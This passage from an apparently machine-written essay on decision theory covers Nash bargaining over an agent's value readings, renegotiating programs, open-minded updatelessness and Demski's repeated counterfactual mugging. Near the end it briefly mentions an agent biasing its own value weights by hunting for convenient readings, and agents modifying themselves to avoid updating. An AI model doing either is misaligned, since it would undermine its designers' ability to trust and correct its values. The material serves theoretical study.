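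The order of discoveries can also matter. Suppose the agent's plan is worth (5, 5), and it discovers one option worth (9, 5) and another worth (6, 9). It adopts whichever it finds first and must then reject the other, because A would lose 3 by switching from (9, 5) to (6, 9), and B would lose 4 by switching the other way. Pei studies a related problem between people, in which each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation, so the parties hesitate to make concessions that could count against them later. An agent can avoid depending on the order by keeping (5, 5) as its disagreement point and bargaining again over all the options found so far. Nash's rule would then choose (9, 5) a third of the time and (6, 9) two thirds of the time, for an expected (7, 7.67).

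### Programs that renegotiate from a default

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) shows how computer programs can renegotiate without first agreeing on a bargain. Each program has a default way of playing and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. Each program reads the other's code and works out what would happen if both played their defaults. If both rules would replace that outcome with the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they play their defaults.

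In their example, two assistants have to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, nobody meets and both people get 0. Programs that can renegotiate could then agree on the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each party prefers some program that renegotiates, though one might expect it to refuse in order to keep its bargaining power. The proof assumes that the party is sure the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and that it chooses to renegotiate when the expected payoffs are equal. Under similar assumptions, each party also prefers programs that guarantee it at least the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. That payoff is 1 in the scheduling example.

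A single agent can easily meet these conditions because it can inspect all its own procedures and use one rule for improvements, and its readings can't punish one another. But the guarantee may be very weak. In the display hall, the Pareto-optimal outcomes run from (10, 0) to (0, 1), so each reading's lowest payoff among them is 0. This kind of renegotiation is useful mainly when separate parts of an agent plan for different readings and might interfere with one another. It doesn't determine how to divide the gains from cooperation.

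### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues propose that an agent keep to its policy when it receives evidence it foresaw, but reconsider the policy when it acquires a new concept. Their *open-minded* agent asks what probabilities it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it can conceive of now. It then follows the best policy by those probabilities, among the policies consistent with what it has already done. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new concept and continues with its old policy.

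They illustrate the difference with a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. One driver's opponent can predict that driver's policy. The driver loses 10 in a crash, 1 by swerving while the opponent dares, and nothing by daring while the opponent swerves. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that the driver will always dare, so the driver adopts that policy. The opponent then dares anyway, and the driver realises for the first time that some opponents dare whatever they predict.

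If the driver should have given such opponents a probability of p from the start, always daring is worth −10p, while swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1. The open-minded driver therefore swerves if p is above 0.1, but the closed-minded driver dares whatever p is.

A normal opponent that predicts the change of mind can exploit it by daring on purpose, so that the driver thinks of reckless opponents and swerves. The driver then loses 1 to an opponent that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised starting probabilities. They prefer that policy, even though others can sometimes exploit it.

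They leave open whether agents should treat their values in the same way. If we apply the idea to readings, it gives the library agent a procedure for the catalogue. Suppose a full day on the catalogue is worth nothing under A and 8 under B, and the catalogue is available only in the display hall. A new Nash bargain after heads would divide the day equally between A and the catalogue. But if the agent had known about the catalogue before the flip, it would still have planned to spend the whole day on A after heads, because B does so well after tails. The open-minded agent therefore keeps to its plan.

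If a day on the catalogue were worth 40 under B, the best early plan would have given 3/8 of the day to the catalogue, and the agent should now do the same. The discovery changes the plan only as much as it would have before the flip.

The same procedure gives reading C a weight. The agent estimates the starting weight it would have given C had it thought of C at the beginning, then multiplies this by the likelihood of the evidence under C's model. If C has no model of its own, only the starting weight matters. This fills the gap in the weight-shifting formula, but the agent needs a way to assign starting weights to any list of readings, and neither reverse Bayesianism nor Macé and colleagues provide one.

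People can manipulate how readings are weighted, even though the readings themselves are not agents. An engineer who favours B could try to promote it by choosing which new concepts the agent encounters. The agent could have a similar effect by searching harder for readings that support a convenient action. Assigning starting weights by a fixed method, before working out which actions each new reading supports, would reduce this risk.

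The agent also needs a way to tell a new concept from an unwelcome result that it foresaw. If it could describe the coin landing heads as a new concept, it could escape any commitment. Demski would draw the line elsewhere, and would also let an agent revise its starting probabilities when it learns that they were the wrong ones to use. In one of Demski's examples, a machine is unsure which of two sets of starting probabilities its designers would endorse. If acting on a mixture of the two would be a disaster when judged by the correct set, the machine should find out which set is correct instead of staying committed to the mixture.

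Demski supports this with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. The predictor returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent pays every time, so after 100 weeks it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a result that never happened. Demski suggests, without fully endorsing it as a requirement, that an agent might take each fact into account after a delay.

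The standard objection is that such an agent is dynamically inconsistent, so it has a reason to change itself into one that never updates. Demski replies that nobody has proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either, and that an agent with very broad starting probabilities may have good reason to doubt those probabilities. Macé and colleagues also accept that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded, for example if it expected new concepts to lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse.
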